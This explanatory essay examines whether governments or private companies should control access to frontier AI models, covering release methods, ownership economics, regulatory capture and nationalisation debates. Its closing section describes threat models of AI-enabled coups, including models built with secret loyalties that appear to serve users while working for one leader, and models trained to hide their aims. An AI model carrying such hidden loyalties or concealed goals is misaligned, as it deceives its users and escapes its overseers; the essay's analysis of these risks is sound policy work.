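# Governments or private companies as stewards of AI models: political motives, profit motives and the control of access

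## What it means to control access to an AI model

A handful of companies build the most capable AI models, called frontier models, and whoever holds such a model decides who else may use it. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5, a model it had already released, because officials feared that users could get around its safeguards. Anthropic switched the model off for everyone in order to comply, but objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a narrow flaw was no reason to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users.

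The quarrel raises the question of who should be the steward of an AI model. A steward holds the model and decides, on behalf of others as well as itself, who may use it and how. The public has to trust firms with a great deal of money at stake if companies are the stewards, while governments may make these decisions in secret and with little public approval. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* described the choice in roughly these terms a few days after the shutdown.

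### Weights, hosting and release

A trained model consists mostly of weights, the numbers used to compute an answer to a request. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model. Everyone else can use it only if someone who runs it gives them access.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a range of ways to share a model. At one end, nobody outside the company can use it. The next levels let people use the model through an app, then through a programming interface (an API) that lets other software send requests, and then through an API that also lets customers retrain the model for their own needs. Further along, the company makes the weights available for download, and at the far end it also publishes the training data and code.

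Hosted access means using a model over the internet while its owner keeps the weights. The owner runs the model on its own or rented computers and can withdraw access by no longer answering requests. The researcher Toby Shevlane named this kind of arrangement structured access, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) says its appeal is that the developer can enforce its rules, monitor use and revoke access. However, people keep the answers they have already collected, and a competitor with enough of them can train its own model on them, which the industry calls distillation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a crackdown on large-scale distillation, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

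Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot shut off access afterwards. Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take the files down, which stops casual users, but determined users will find a copy elsewhere. The developer cannot make anyone install a safety fix either. Licence terms also give the developer little control. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) gives the example of Meta, whose licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but they were allegedly used for military purposes anyway.

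Anyone who downloads a free model file still needs hardware to run it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) priced the hardware for two large open-weight models of the time. Even in compressed form, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needed at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $200,000 before servers. DeepSeek v3 needed about $256,000 worth of chips. Renting from a cloud company is often more practical, but the company can turn a customer away. The customer can then take the same file to another host, which nobody can do with Fable 5. People who run a model on their own machines have a version that never changes, and no outsider can shut it off or see what they do with it.

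Gated release means releasing a model only to users whom a company or government has approved. The developer may keep the weights or let approved users download them, and this determines whether access can later be revoked. Anthropic gave selected firms that look after critical software first access to its Mythos model but kept the weights, so it can still cut off their access. *Beyond the Binary* proposes letting only credentialed researchers download some powerful models, in which case a researcher who lost approval would still have the file.

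### Six decisions inside one word

"Control" sounds like a single thing that a company or a state either has or lacks. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, break it down into which groups get what style of access to which parts of a model, and under what circumstances. The events of 2026 suggest a slightly longer list, because people also fought over what happens before and after access:

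- Whether to build the model. In late November Anthropic put off the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, chiefly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports it as the company's own choice.
- Whether to release it. Amodei has offered to give up part of this one: Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) covers an essay in which he argued that the government should have the legal power to block dangerous deployments. Days later an official went further, and said that any future model above Mythos's level would have to go through the government first, according to Fortune (2026).
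- Who may use it. By July the Trump administration was dictating which companies could have new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, as Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, described.
- For what purposes. Anthropic refuses to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon rejects the idea that a supplier can set such limits.
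- When to withdraw it. This was the June dispute.
- Who may inspect it. Leading AI companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

Control over access to a model can be divided among several organisations. Suppose the board of Alder, a private company, decides to train a model. A national agency must approve its release. Alder chooses its own customers, but the agency has barred it from serving foreign banks, and Alder's terms forbid anyone to screen job applicants with the model. A university laboratory may examine the weights twice a year. The weights are stored in a data centre owned by Birch, a cloud company, which can cut the power if a bill goes unpaid.

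Of those with some control over Alder's model, the agency has the grandest title, but Birch can act fastest, even though no statute gave it that role. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* makes the same point about real cloud companies and suggests they may become regulators of a sort. Amazon, which runs one of the largest clouds, reportedly took the worry about Fable 5 to officials.

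### From private to state ownership

Control over these decisions can range from purely private to purely public. At the private end, companies own the models and regulate themselves. The accord that President Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026 comes close to this. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and a board committee to which all of them report. The accord creates no new regulatory requirement.

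Under regulation, the company still owns the model, but a law sets conditions and an agency enforces them. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a hybrid public-private regulator modelled on the agency that oversees American brokers and stock markets. The MAIAM paper proposes shifting more decisions to regulators and having them, instead of developers, run the tiers that determine what each user can access.

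Soft nationalisation is the growth of state control over AI companies that remain privately owned. The Cairo Review essay describes it as an escalation. The state first demands test results and incident reports. Then it seeks a say over particular deployments and users, and later it brings the companies into classified work and directs some of their capacity. It seizes them outright only if these measures fail or a crisis hits. According to the essay, the United States has already begun this process, while China practises "state steering" because Beijing has so many other ways to pressure a company that it has little need to own one.

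The stages describe the kinds of control better than the order in which they occur. The self-policing accord came three months after the essay and looks like a step back towards private control. Yet Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House task force on AI, has said the government would probably impose export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate". It is hard to say how voluntary the accord was when the same companies were under an open-ended threat.

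State ownership comes in degrees. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that leading AI companies give US sovereign funds a five per cent stake. A stake that size would bring the public some money but, on its own, control over almost none of the six decisions. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) argues for full nationalisation if the two companies fail in the financial markets. The government should then turn them into public laboratories under congressional oversight, with the data centres run like water or electricity utilities.

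Open release falls outside the range between private and government control. Whether a private company or a state laboratory publishes a model's weights, it gives up the decisions about who may use the model and when to withdraw it. The government loses control of these decisions too, because there is no longer a supplier it can order to restrict or withdraw access. It can still punish people who commit crimes with the model.

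### Three positions

Supporters of company control mostly accept some outside checking. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI plan, argues against both nationalisation and a licensing agency. He would leave much of the verification of companies' safety claims to private bodies. OpenAI adds in *People must remain in control of the future* that competition between companies helps keep power from concentrating.

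Supporters of state control want government to make decisions this important. Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI told Axios that the players in a sport cannot also be the referee, and he would give government the authority even with its present abilities. Schneier and Sanders would also put the models under public ownership, so that the people running them are accountable to voters rather than shareholders.

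The third camp trusts neither governments nor companies, and favours decentralised access, in which many independent parties can run a model and none can shut the others out. The Economist's *How to make AI safe—and free of America and China* reaches this position from the standpoint of other countries' governments. It predicts that America and China will restrict their models for economic and strategic gain, and recommends local data centres and the ability to switch to open-weight models as insurance.

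Many people combine these approaches. Amodei would keep the companies private and let the government veto dangerous releases. He would also keep open-weight models legal, but require safety tests for any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now heads a security research centre at Georgetown University, told Axios that neither industry nor government should have full control.

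### Five tests of a steward

A steward first needs to be able to tell a dangerous model from a harmless one. Government officials and Anthropic disagreed about how serious a method of getting around Fable 5's safeguards was, and at least one of them misjudged it. Officials thought it serious enough for an emergency order, while Anthropic looked at a demonstration and concluded that other public models could find the same software flaws without any workaround.

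A steward's motives matter separately from its competence, because a competent steward can still want the wrong thing. The profit motive is the pressure that revenue, investors and competition put on a company's decisions. Toner worries that it pushes companies to launch fast and rush any checks before release. The political motive is the pressure on officials to hold power, reward allies, punish opponents and compete with rival nations.

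Accountability in controlling access has three parts: published rules, stated reasons, and a way to appeal. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, finds that the US executive currently offers none of these when it acts against a model. The record supports much of this finding. Anthropic wrote that the June order gave no details of the security concern, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the administration had not published the testing framework it finalised in August. Companies are not obviously more accountable. Under the September accord, the outside auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board.

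Security of custody means protecting a model's weights from theft. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no publicly confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025, but it expresses doubt that AI data centres could withstand the best-equipped attackers, and notes that companies lack governments' classified intelligence about threats. A thief would get the model without its safeguards and would have no reputation to protect.

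The last test is reversibility, or how much of a mistake the steward can undo. A government that wrongly blocks a hosted model can restore access later; US officials lifted the Fable 5 restriction on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it. Nobody can recall weights released by mistake. This difference seems to favour caution, but delay can have lasting effects too. Kembery and colleagues point out that safety researchers need access while models are still fairly harmless. Mint's *America should not imprison frontier AI* warns that holding back several generations of models would give great power to the few with access, and then release a sudden jump in ability on everyone else.

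No one kind of evidence covers all five tests. Economic theory can predict motives but is little help in judging whether a particular agency can interpret a test result. Case reports show whether a steward gave reasons and how quickly it corrected itself, though the cases are few and most come from one country in one year. History is more useful for judging custody, because leaks and thefts can take years to be discovered. Tests of what models write can reveal traces of an owner's motives but not who gets access. Measurements of open-weight models help in judging reversibility, because if the best one is only a few months behind a hosted model, blocking the hosted model delays access to similar capabilities by only those months. Surveys measure whom people trust, but the public may trust a steward that fails all five tests.

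## What economic theory predicts about profit-seeking and political owners

Economists have long studied when a government should run a service itself and when it should pay a private company to run it, a question closely related to the stewardship of AI models. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) models this choice with prisons in mind. It starts from the fact that contracts are incomplete. A government can specify how many meals a prisoner gets, but it cannot list every situation in which a guard may use force.

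If a government could write a contract that covered every situation, ownership of a prison would make no difference, because a state-employed warden and a private company would have to provide the same service. Ownership matters when something happens that the contract does not cover, because the owner then decides what to do. Economists call this power residual control rights.

### Two kinds of effort

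In the model, a single manager runs the prison and can put effort into cutting costs and improving quality. Cost-cutting effort e saves c(e) but lowers quality by b(e). Quality-improving effort i adds β(i), net of the improvement's cost. Each unit of effort costs the manager one unit of money. Neither kind of effort breaches the contract, and the parties cannot write either into it because nobody can prove in court how much took place.

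The best outcome for society is the one that maximises

c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i.

This happens when the last unit of each kind of effort adds a net benefit equal to its cost: c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 and β′(i) = 1, where the prime mark means the rate of change as effort increases.

A private owner can cut costs without asking anyone. The owner keeps the whole saving while the public bears the loss of quality, b, so the owner ignores b and keeps cutting until c′(e) = 1. But the owner gets paid for improving quality only by striking a new deal with the government. Hart and colleagues assume that the two sides split the gains from any such deal equally, so the owner invests in improvements only until ½β′(i) = 1. The owner therefore cuts costs too much and improves quality too little.

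A public employee needs the government's permission both to cut costs and to improve quality. The two sides bargain over the net gain from a cost cut, c − b, so the employee has to take the damage to quality into account. But the employee gets less of any gain, because the government could hire someone else and keep part of the idea. Only a fraction λ of the gain depends on the employee, who receives half of that. The conditions become (λ/2)(c′(e) − b′(e)) = 1 and (λ/2)β′(i) = 1, so the employee puts too little effort into both cutting costs and improving quality.

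### A worked example

Suppose c = 8√e, β = 8√i and λ is one half, so the public employee gets a quarter of any gain. Suppose cost-cutting also does heavy damage, with b = 6√e.

When cutting costs, the private owner considers only the saving. An extra unit of effort saves 4/√e, which equals 1 when e = 16. The owner saves 32 at a cost of 16 in effort and so gains 16, but the public loses 24 in quality, which leaves society 8 worse off. For effort spent on improving quality, half of 4/√i equals 1 when i = 4. That effort adds 16 and costs 4, a gain of 12. The total benefit under private ownership is 12 − 8 = 4.

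The public employee considers the saving minus the damage, which is 2√e. The extra gain from more cost-cutting is 1/√e, and a quarter of that equals 1 when e = 1/16, so the employee does hardly any cost-cutting and society gains only 0.44 from it. The extra gain from more work on quality is 4/√i, and a quarter of that equals 1 when i = 1. This work adds 8 and costs 1, for a net gain of 7, which brings the total to about 7.4.

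Now suppose the damage is light, b = 2√e. The private owner behaves as before, but the public loses only 8. Cost-cutting therefore brings a net gain of 32 − 8 − 16 = 8, and the total rises to 20. The employee now bargains over 6√e and chooses e = 9/16, which adds 3.9 to the 7 from quality, for a total of about 10.9.

| | Best possible | Private owner | Public employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Heavy damage, b = 6√e** | | | |
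| Effort on cutting costs | 1 | 16 | 0.06 |
| Effort on quality | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| Change in quality | +26 | −8 | +6.5 |
| Total benefit | 17 | 4 | 7.4 |
| **Light damage, b = 2√e** | | | |
| Effort on cutting costs | 9 | 16 | 0.56 |
| Effort on quality | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| Change in quality | +26 | +8 | +6.5 |
| Total benefit | 25 | 20 | 10.9 |

Hart and colleagues prove in general that costs are always lower under the private owner than under the public employee, but quality can be better or worse. With these numbers, public ownership becomes better than private once b reaches about 5√e, or roughly five-eighths of the saving.

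The employee's share matters just as much. If it falls from a quarter to an eighth and the damage stays heavy, the total under public ownership drops to just under 4, the same as under private ownership. Public ownership can therefore lose its whole advantage when the state gives its staff too little incentive.

Hart and colleagues assume that a cost cut never does more damage than it saves, though they say the other case is easy to analyse. It is an important case for dangerous technology. With b = 12√e, the employee makes no cuts at all and the total is 7, while the private owner cuts as much as ever and the total is −20. (They also assume that damage grows at least in proportion to effort. A square root breaks this assumption, but the solutions above still hold.)

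### What a contract for an AI model would leave out

AI companies sell mainly to businesses and the public, so they are not government contractors in the way a prison company is. But Hart and colleagues note that regulation is also a kind of incomplete contract. Cost-cutting can then mean any saving of money or time that the rules fail to prevent.

Prison contracts have such gaps. Most of the American Correctional Association's 463 standards for adult prisons require a written policy on some matter without saying what the policy must contain. In Tennessee, a private prison reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff over fifteen months, while two comparable state prisons reported 21 and 51. The state rated all three highly and thought the private prison might have reported injuries more fully. With only three prisons and uncertain reporting, this is weak evidence that private owners cut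 quality, but it shows that a prison can meet its contract without anyone being sure how safe it is.

Safety work on an AI model has the same problem. A rule can require a company to test a model for hacking ability before release, but it is much harder to require the testers to search thoroughly. They might stop at the first clean result, or the company might move its best people to the next product. The companies' September accord with the White House calls for procedures like the ones that fill the prison standards.

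Fair access is also hard to specify. Suppose a law requires Alder, the imaginary AI company from earlier, to treat all applicants for its model equally. Alder could still answer a competitor's application three months late or judge its security paperwork inadequate. Alder could give a plausible reason for each delay or refusal, and a court would struggle to distinguish caution from self-interest.

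Restraint may be the hardest thing to write into a contract. It includes holding back a model that is not ready and declining to exploit what customers reveal about their businesses. Outsiders have little to inspect when a company chooses not to act.

Public ownership would weaken the incentive to skimp on all three. It would also weaken the incentive to invent better safety methods, since these are quality improvements. But a researcher in a state laboratory who gets little credit for a good idea can take the next one to a private competitor, which the model leaves out.

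### The case against profit-seeking companies

When a release goes wrong, much of the harm may fall on people who never bought anything from the company. Suppose a release would earn Alder $300 million but carries a one in a hundred chance of doing $50 billion of damage to others. The average harm is $500 million, so society would be better off without the release. Alder would go ahead if it did not have to pay for the damage. It might go ahead even if it had to pay, because a company worth $10 billion cannot lose more than that, so its average loss would be only $100 million.

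Competition can make the outcome worse for both companies and the public. Suppose Alder and a rival each have a new model and could spend another three months testing it. If both test, each earns 10. If one releases at once while the other tests, the first earns 14 and the other 4. If both release at once, each earns 7. Releasing at once earns more whatever the other company does, so both do it. Both then earn less than if they had waited, and the public gets two models with less testing.

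Founders' good intentions may not survive competitive pressure. Schneier and Sanders point out that the founders of OpenAI, and later of Anthropic, set up their companies because they distrusted firms such as Google and Meta with AI. They argue that the market then turned both into the kind of company their founders had feared. This interpretation of two company histories fits the theory, but it cannot show what a state laboratory would have done under the same pressure from China.

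The third complaint is about market power. Arab News' *Governing AI for the public interest* gives an older estimate that Amazon, Google and Microsoft control 67 per cent of the cloud computing market, on which AI development depends. A company with few competitors can charge more and cut off a customer who has no other supplier.

The second and third complaints conflict. A monopolist has no rival to race and can take its time over testing, while breaking up a monopoly creates more competitors who might race. Anyone who makes both complaints needs to say which worries them more.

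Defenders of private companies can also cite Hart and colleagues, who find that competition gives private firms the right incentives when customers buy for themselves and can judge quality. A company that makes its model slower or less accurate to save money will lose users. But competition protects only the kinds of quality that buyers notice and care about. A bank can test whether a model writes good code, but it has much less reason to pay extra for a model that refuses to help a stranger attack a hospital.

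### Politicians as owners

The analysis so far has assumed a benevolent government. Public choice theory instead treats officials as people with their own interests, as economists treat everyone else.

Two of the same economists, Shleifer and Vishny, had already written about state-owned companies on this basis in *Politicians and Firms*. They observe that such companies are supposed to correct the failures of private ones but often do the reverse. They cite overstaffed national airlines, an Italian steel plant that paid workers but never made any steel, and state enterprises in Eastern Europe that were among the worst polluters. The top politicians usually knew about the waste and accepted it because it won them support.

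Suppose a minister wants a company to hire 100 people it does not need, at $60,000 each. If the state owns the company, the Treasury loses $6 million in profits. If private shareholders own it, the minister can offer them a $6 million subsidy to hire the same people, which costs the Treasury just as much. In general, the cost to the Treasury is T = αt + (1 − α)wL, where α is the share of profits in private hands, t the subsidy, w the wage and L the number of unneeded workers.

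Selling the company therefore does not by itself end political influence over it. Shleifer and Vishny show that if politicians and managers can bribe each other freely, neither control of the company nor ownership of its profits affects efficiency, because the two sides always reach the same bargain. Without bribes, the company runs more efficiently when managers control it. Who owns the profits also matters if there is a limit on how much a government can decently subsidise a profitable company. Profitable companies can then escape political control, while loss-making ones keep doing politicians favours in return for money.

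An official might want different favours from an AI company, such as early access for an ally or a service cut off for an opponent, but the bargaining would be much the same. In June, Fortune (2026) described leading AI companies as losing tens of billions of dollars a year, with Anthropic a partial exception. By Shleifer and Vishny's logic, politicians can easily steer a company that needs public contracts or a rescue, whoever owns it. *The Costs of Political Influence* (2016) gives some supporting evidence from developing countries, where politically influential firms enjoyed better business conditions but gave up some of their freedom to dismiss workers.

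Politicians who abuse their office in different ways prefer different owners. Hart and colleagues show that a politician who takes bribes will want to privatise a prison, because a buyer will pay a bribe to get years of future profits, while a public warden who could lose the job tomorrow has little reason to pay one. A politician who rewards supporters with jobs will want to keep the prison public. So before deciding whether a government or companies should control AI models, it helps to know whether bribery or patronage is more common in that country.

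### How companies capture their regulators

Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain the regulation they are under and shape it for their own benefit. Economists now call this capture, though Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article.

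This happens because only some groups find it worth the trouble to lobby. A rule might cost 100 million households $10 each and give five companies $200 million each. No household will spend a week studying the rule to save $10, but each company will hire lawyers. Stigler took this reasoning from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that small, compact groups organise more easily than large, scattered ones (ProMarket, 2021). Voting does little to correct the imbalance because, unlike a shopper who can switch airlines, a voter who dislikes one rule has to choose a representative who will decide on hundreds.

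Stigler listed four things that industries seek from the state, and each has a possible counterpart in AI:

- Money. Airlines received $1.5 billion in "air mail" subsidies up to 1968, even if they carried no mail. AI companies could ask for subsidised electricity.
- Barriers to newcomers. The US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. A licence to train large models could have the same effect.
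- Limits on substitutes. Butter producers wanted to suppress margarine, and a company that sells hosted access might feel the same way about free open-weight models.
- Fixed prices, which AI companies have less obvious use for while they are still fighting for customers.

Stigler's evidence included limits on truck loads that are hard to explain on safety grounds. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana allowed trucks to carry 14,000 pounds if they served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if they served two or more and so competed with the railways.

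Sam Peltzman, another economist in this tradition, preferred a milder claim about capture. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) illustrates it with drug testing rules, which protect patients but can also help large companies, because small ones struggle to afford the trials. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) adds that regulation is sometimes, but not always, worse than the problem it addresses. Peltzman's claim seems to fit AI better. Mandatory safety tests could prevent real harm and still keep small companies out, so large companies' support for a rule does not prove that the rule is bad.

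Opponents of regulation cite regulatory capture as a reason to leave companies alone. Supporters of nationalisation can cite it too, arguing that a state laboratory has no private shareholders to lobby for it. But Shleifer and Vishny's examples suggest that unions, regions that want a data centre, and friends of the ruling party would take the shareholders' place.

### The state as shareholder, customer and regulator

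A government can also own part of an AI company while buying its products and regulating it. Senator Bernie Sanders's *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* argues for a half share. President Trump has ruled out nationalising the leading laboratories, but he told *TIME* that he might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to TGCOM24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump*.

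The Trump administration has already taken or announced stakes in 41 private businesses, according to a Cato Institute count cited in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Cato Institute's *President Trump's Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill* shows that 22 of those deals had only been announced as of November. The largest stake is in the chipmaker Intel. The government paid $8.9 billion for it, and its value peaked at $61 billion before falling to about $41 billion by October, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*.

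The objection is that a regulator should not own part of a company it regulates. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI is seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion. At that price, a five per cent stake would be worth $70 billion, and if blocking a dangerous model cut the share price by a tenth, the government would lose $7 billion. That is a small sum in the federal budget, but it may matter a good deal to officials who present the government's investments as their achievement. Trump has boasted that the Intel stake made $60 billion.

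Purchasing creates a similar conflict. The economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin asks who would get the contract if the Pentagon owned shares in one supplier and a competitor offered a better price. The media company founder Michael Bloomberg predicts "cronyism", according to Fortune (2026). Schneier and Nathan Sanders oppose such stakes in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, published on Schneier on Security, because the companies would expect favourable policy in return. This objection is compatible with their later case for full nationalisation, since a public laboratory would have no share price to protect.

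Supporters of government stakes can reasonably answer that shares acquired under an act of Congress would come with transparency and rules on conflicts of interest, as *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* (Avi-Yonah, 2026) argues. The paper cites a proposal that points to public funds in Norway, Alaska and California as precedents. However, the administration assembled the present American portfolio deal by deal, without legislation.

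Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, proposes stronger safeguards, under which a separate fund would hold the shares with its voting rights capped or suspended, and the companies would get no protection from competition law, liability or safety rules. This would reduce the conflict, though no law can stop a president from following the share price. It would also leave the government with very little say over the model. To gain more, the government would need either voting power, which would bring the conflict back, or ordinary regulation, which does not require shares.

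### The arguments over nationalising AI

In May 2026, the economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett made one of the fuller cases for public ownership. *Who should own AI?* (Khanna, 2026) summarises it fairly before rejecting it. Baig and Annett argue that AI can do enormous harm in the wrong hands and compare it to nuclear technology, which states control. They add that a handful of companies could turn economic power into political power, and that the public paid for much of the underlying research and supplied the data.

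Hart and colleagues offer a better reason for the nuclear comparison than danger alone. If a private company owned a country's nuclear weapons, it could threaten to withhold them in an emergency unless the government paid. A general could make the same threat, but the government can dismiss a general on suspicion. It would have to wait for a company to clearly breach its contract, and by then it might be too late. If defence or public services come to depend on one company's model, that company will be able to make a similar threat.

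Yet the same paper favours private companies for designing and building weapons, because a government can specify how a missile should perform and because invention matters so much. The case for nationalising AI therefore depends on whether a frontier model is more like a missile or an army. Building a model looks like weapons design, but deciding whom to cut off during a crisis looks more like commanding an army, so Hart and colleagues' reasoning would put that decision in public hands.

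Khanna objects that uranium can be kept behind a fence, while AI consists of code and know-how that have already spread across the world. This objection is strong for open-weight models but weaker for a hosted frontier model, whose weights are stored in a limited number of guarded data centres. Khanna seems to accept this, since he thinks the case for nationalisation is strongest for the most powerful models, rejects nationalisation for chips and applications, and would have the state "hold the keys" to the few systems that could cause a catastrophe.

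His other objection is that state laboratories would be slower and less inventive. The worked example is consistent with this, since the public employee put a quarter as much effort into quality as the private owner. A supporter of nationalisation could reply that slower progress is one of its benefits. CoinGape reports that Altman and Anthropic's chief executive have themselves backed deliberate pacing. But a state owner might not slow down. Trump rejected the idea because of competition with China, and two governments can face the same choice as two companies between testing and releasing.

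Spencer Ackerman makes an angrier case in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026). He attacks a draft bill, backed by Anthropic, that would let regulators block a model if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage. He describes this as permission to harm up to 50. That is unfair, because a threshold for blocking a release does not make smaller harms lawful. Still, a company is helping to write the rule by which the government would judge it, as Stigler would have expected. Ackerman also complains that outsiders cannot see what happens inside the laboratories. Inspectors could fix that without nationalisation, and a government that owned the laboratories might classify everything in them.

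Adam Thierer opposes all of this in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He classes outright ownership, equity stakes and profit-sharing as "hard" or "soft" nationalisation, and argues that each would replace competition with political choices about which firms and technologies deserve support. He sees markets as a way to discover which ideas will work, since no official knows this in advance. He would deal with the risks through broad taxes and general regulation. Taxes also answer Baig and Annett's point about fairness, because a government can use them to share out the profits of AI without nationalising a company.

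The strongest objection to Thierer is that markets discover what somebody will pay for, such as a cheaper way to answer a question. They are much worse at discovering how much testing is needed to protect people who are not customers. Thierer also groups together policies with very different effects. A government fund that held non-voting shares would leave companies competing much as they do now, while a state monopoly would end competition.

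The concentration of power is the hardest argument for either side to answer. Public ownership would take power away from a few executives and give it to a government that already controls the police and the army. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, reminded conservatives that the next Democratic administration would inherit any powers they created, according to The Next Web (2026). Two articles in the left-wing magazine Jacobin also raise doubts. *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026) argues that elites can keep control of a publicly owned technology, and *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that a new owner would not change what AI does to workers. Altman, himself a company boss, has said it might be better for a government to build human-level AI, though he thought this unlikely, as Futurism reported in March.

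### How large the effects are

Which owner is better depends on the size of the forces that theory identifies. In the worked example, private ownership was better when cost-cutting did damage of 2√e and worse when it did 6√e. For an AI company, the comparison would be between the harm from, say, a month less of safety testing and the company's gain from releasing a month sooner. None of these economists has an estimate of how that harm compares with the gain.

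Researchers have compared public and private ownership in other industries. Hart and colleagues put private prisons at perhaps 10 per cent cheaper than public ones, and Shleifer and Vishny cite findings that American municipal agencies employ 20 to 30 per cent more people than private contractors for the same work. Both figures concern costs, which are the easy part to measure. On corruption, *State Ownership and Corruption* (Billon and Gillanders, 2015) found that a one per cent increase in state ownership was associated with a $125 fall in a firm's total bribes per year. An association that small, among ordinary firms, is weak evidence of what a government would do with a model that could break into a rival's computers.

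Economists also disagree about why public employees have weak incentives. Hart and colleagues assume that public managers are easier to replace than private ones. *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership* attributes the weak incentives to soft budgets, meaning that a state is more willing to cover the losses of an organisation it controls. If Hart and colleagues are right, a state laboratory could improve its results by giving its researchers more secure posts and a larger share of the credit. The government would instead need to make a believable threat to let the laboratory fail if soft budgets are the cause, which is difficult when it regards AI as vital to national security.

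## Arguments for dividing control or spreading access widely

In economic theory, both companies and governments have reasons to misuse an AI model, and some people conclude that neither should control one alone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CBS News in September 2026 that a single government could abuse AI just as easily as a single company. He suggested joint oversight by a group of democratically elected governments, which he thought would take years to arrange. This proposal serves his interests because his company would keep its models in the meantime.

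Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on AI safety at OpenAI, takes a similar view in *All Watched Over*. He thinks nobody should have a monopoly on intelligence, including governments, safety-minded companies and AI systems themselves.

People who favor dividing control or spreading access widely argue that anyone with exclusive access to a powerful model has motives to abuse it, that a few insiders can take over the company or government that holds it, and that nobody outside can stop a sole holder who misuses it.

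### Motives for abuse

Barak worries about well-meaning people as well as the profit and political motives, because people who believe the good side must win can come to think that the end justifies the means. Their response can be wrong even when the danger is real. He notes that there were real Soviet spies in the McCarthy era and that the National Security Agency faced real terrorists in Edward Snowden's time there, but he thinks the loss of freedom was not worth it in either case.

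Both of Barak's examples concern governments. *Build AI by the People, for the People*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, gives examples from companies. It accuses Facebook of lying about how it enabled Russian interference in the 2016 US election, and points out that Google dropped its "don't be evil" pledge before firing its best-known ethicist.

The argument for dividing control or spreading access widely requires only a modest chance that a president or chief executive would abuse a powerful model, if the damage would be very large. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to giving a small group "extreme and opaque power" and then hoping they use it wisely, Unchained reported.

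### Takeover from within

Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, and these people can refuse. The research group Forethought, which studies how societies might handle very advanced AI, argues in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI able to do these people's jobs would remove this obstacle.

In a company, the takeover might begin when the chief executive replaces senior engineers with AI systems that follow any legal instruction. The executive tells these systems to build a secret loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models appear to serve their users but work for the executive. Each generation passes the loyalty to the next, and eventually the army buys robots that run on one of these models.

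A president could act more openly. As head of the armed forces, a president can insist that military AI obey presidential orders, and can use a crisis to rush it into service before anyone has settled how it should respond to an illegal order. Both leaders have everyday reasons to want AI systems that answer to them personally, because obedient staff are convenient, even if neither is planning a coup at the start.

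Leaders could also keep the best models for themselves. A company might restrict its staff's access for security reasons but make an exception for the chief executive. Once AI can do the research, the company needs fewer human researchers, so there are fewer people who might notice something wrong and report it.

The argument about AI-enabled coups concerns AI that outperforms the best human experts at planning, hacking and weapons design, and no such coup has happened. Singular and secret loyalties in AI systems would also matter much less until governments or armies used such AI widely. Part of the argument has experimental support, since researchers have trained models to hide their aims until they get a chance to act. But Forethought described this deception in 2025 as basic and easy to discover. The argument is more convincing as a reason to treat companies and governments alike, because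 a chief executive and a president could follow much the same steps.

### Whether a sole holder escapes all checks

Barak credits America's success over 250 years to its checks and balances, not to the virtue of its presidents. But those checks divide authority within a single government. The country has one army, which Congress funds and the president commands, and the courts can rule on its conduct. A single AI project could have a similar arrangement, so the claim that a sole holder faces no check is the weakest of the three.

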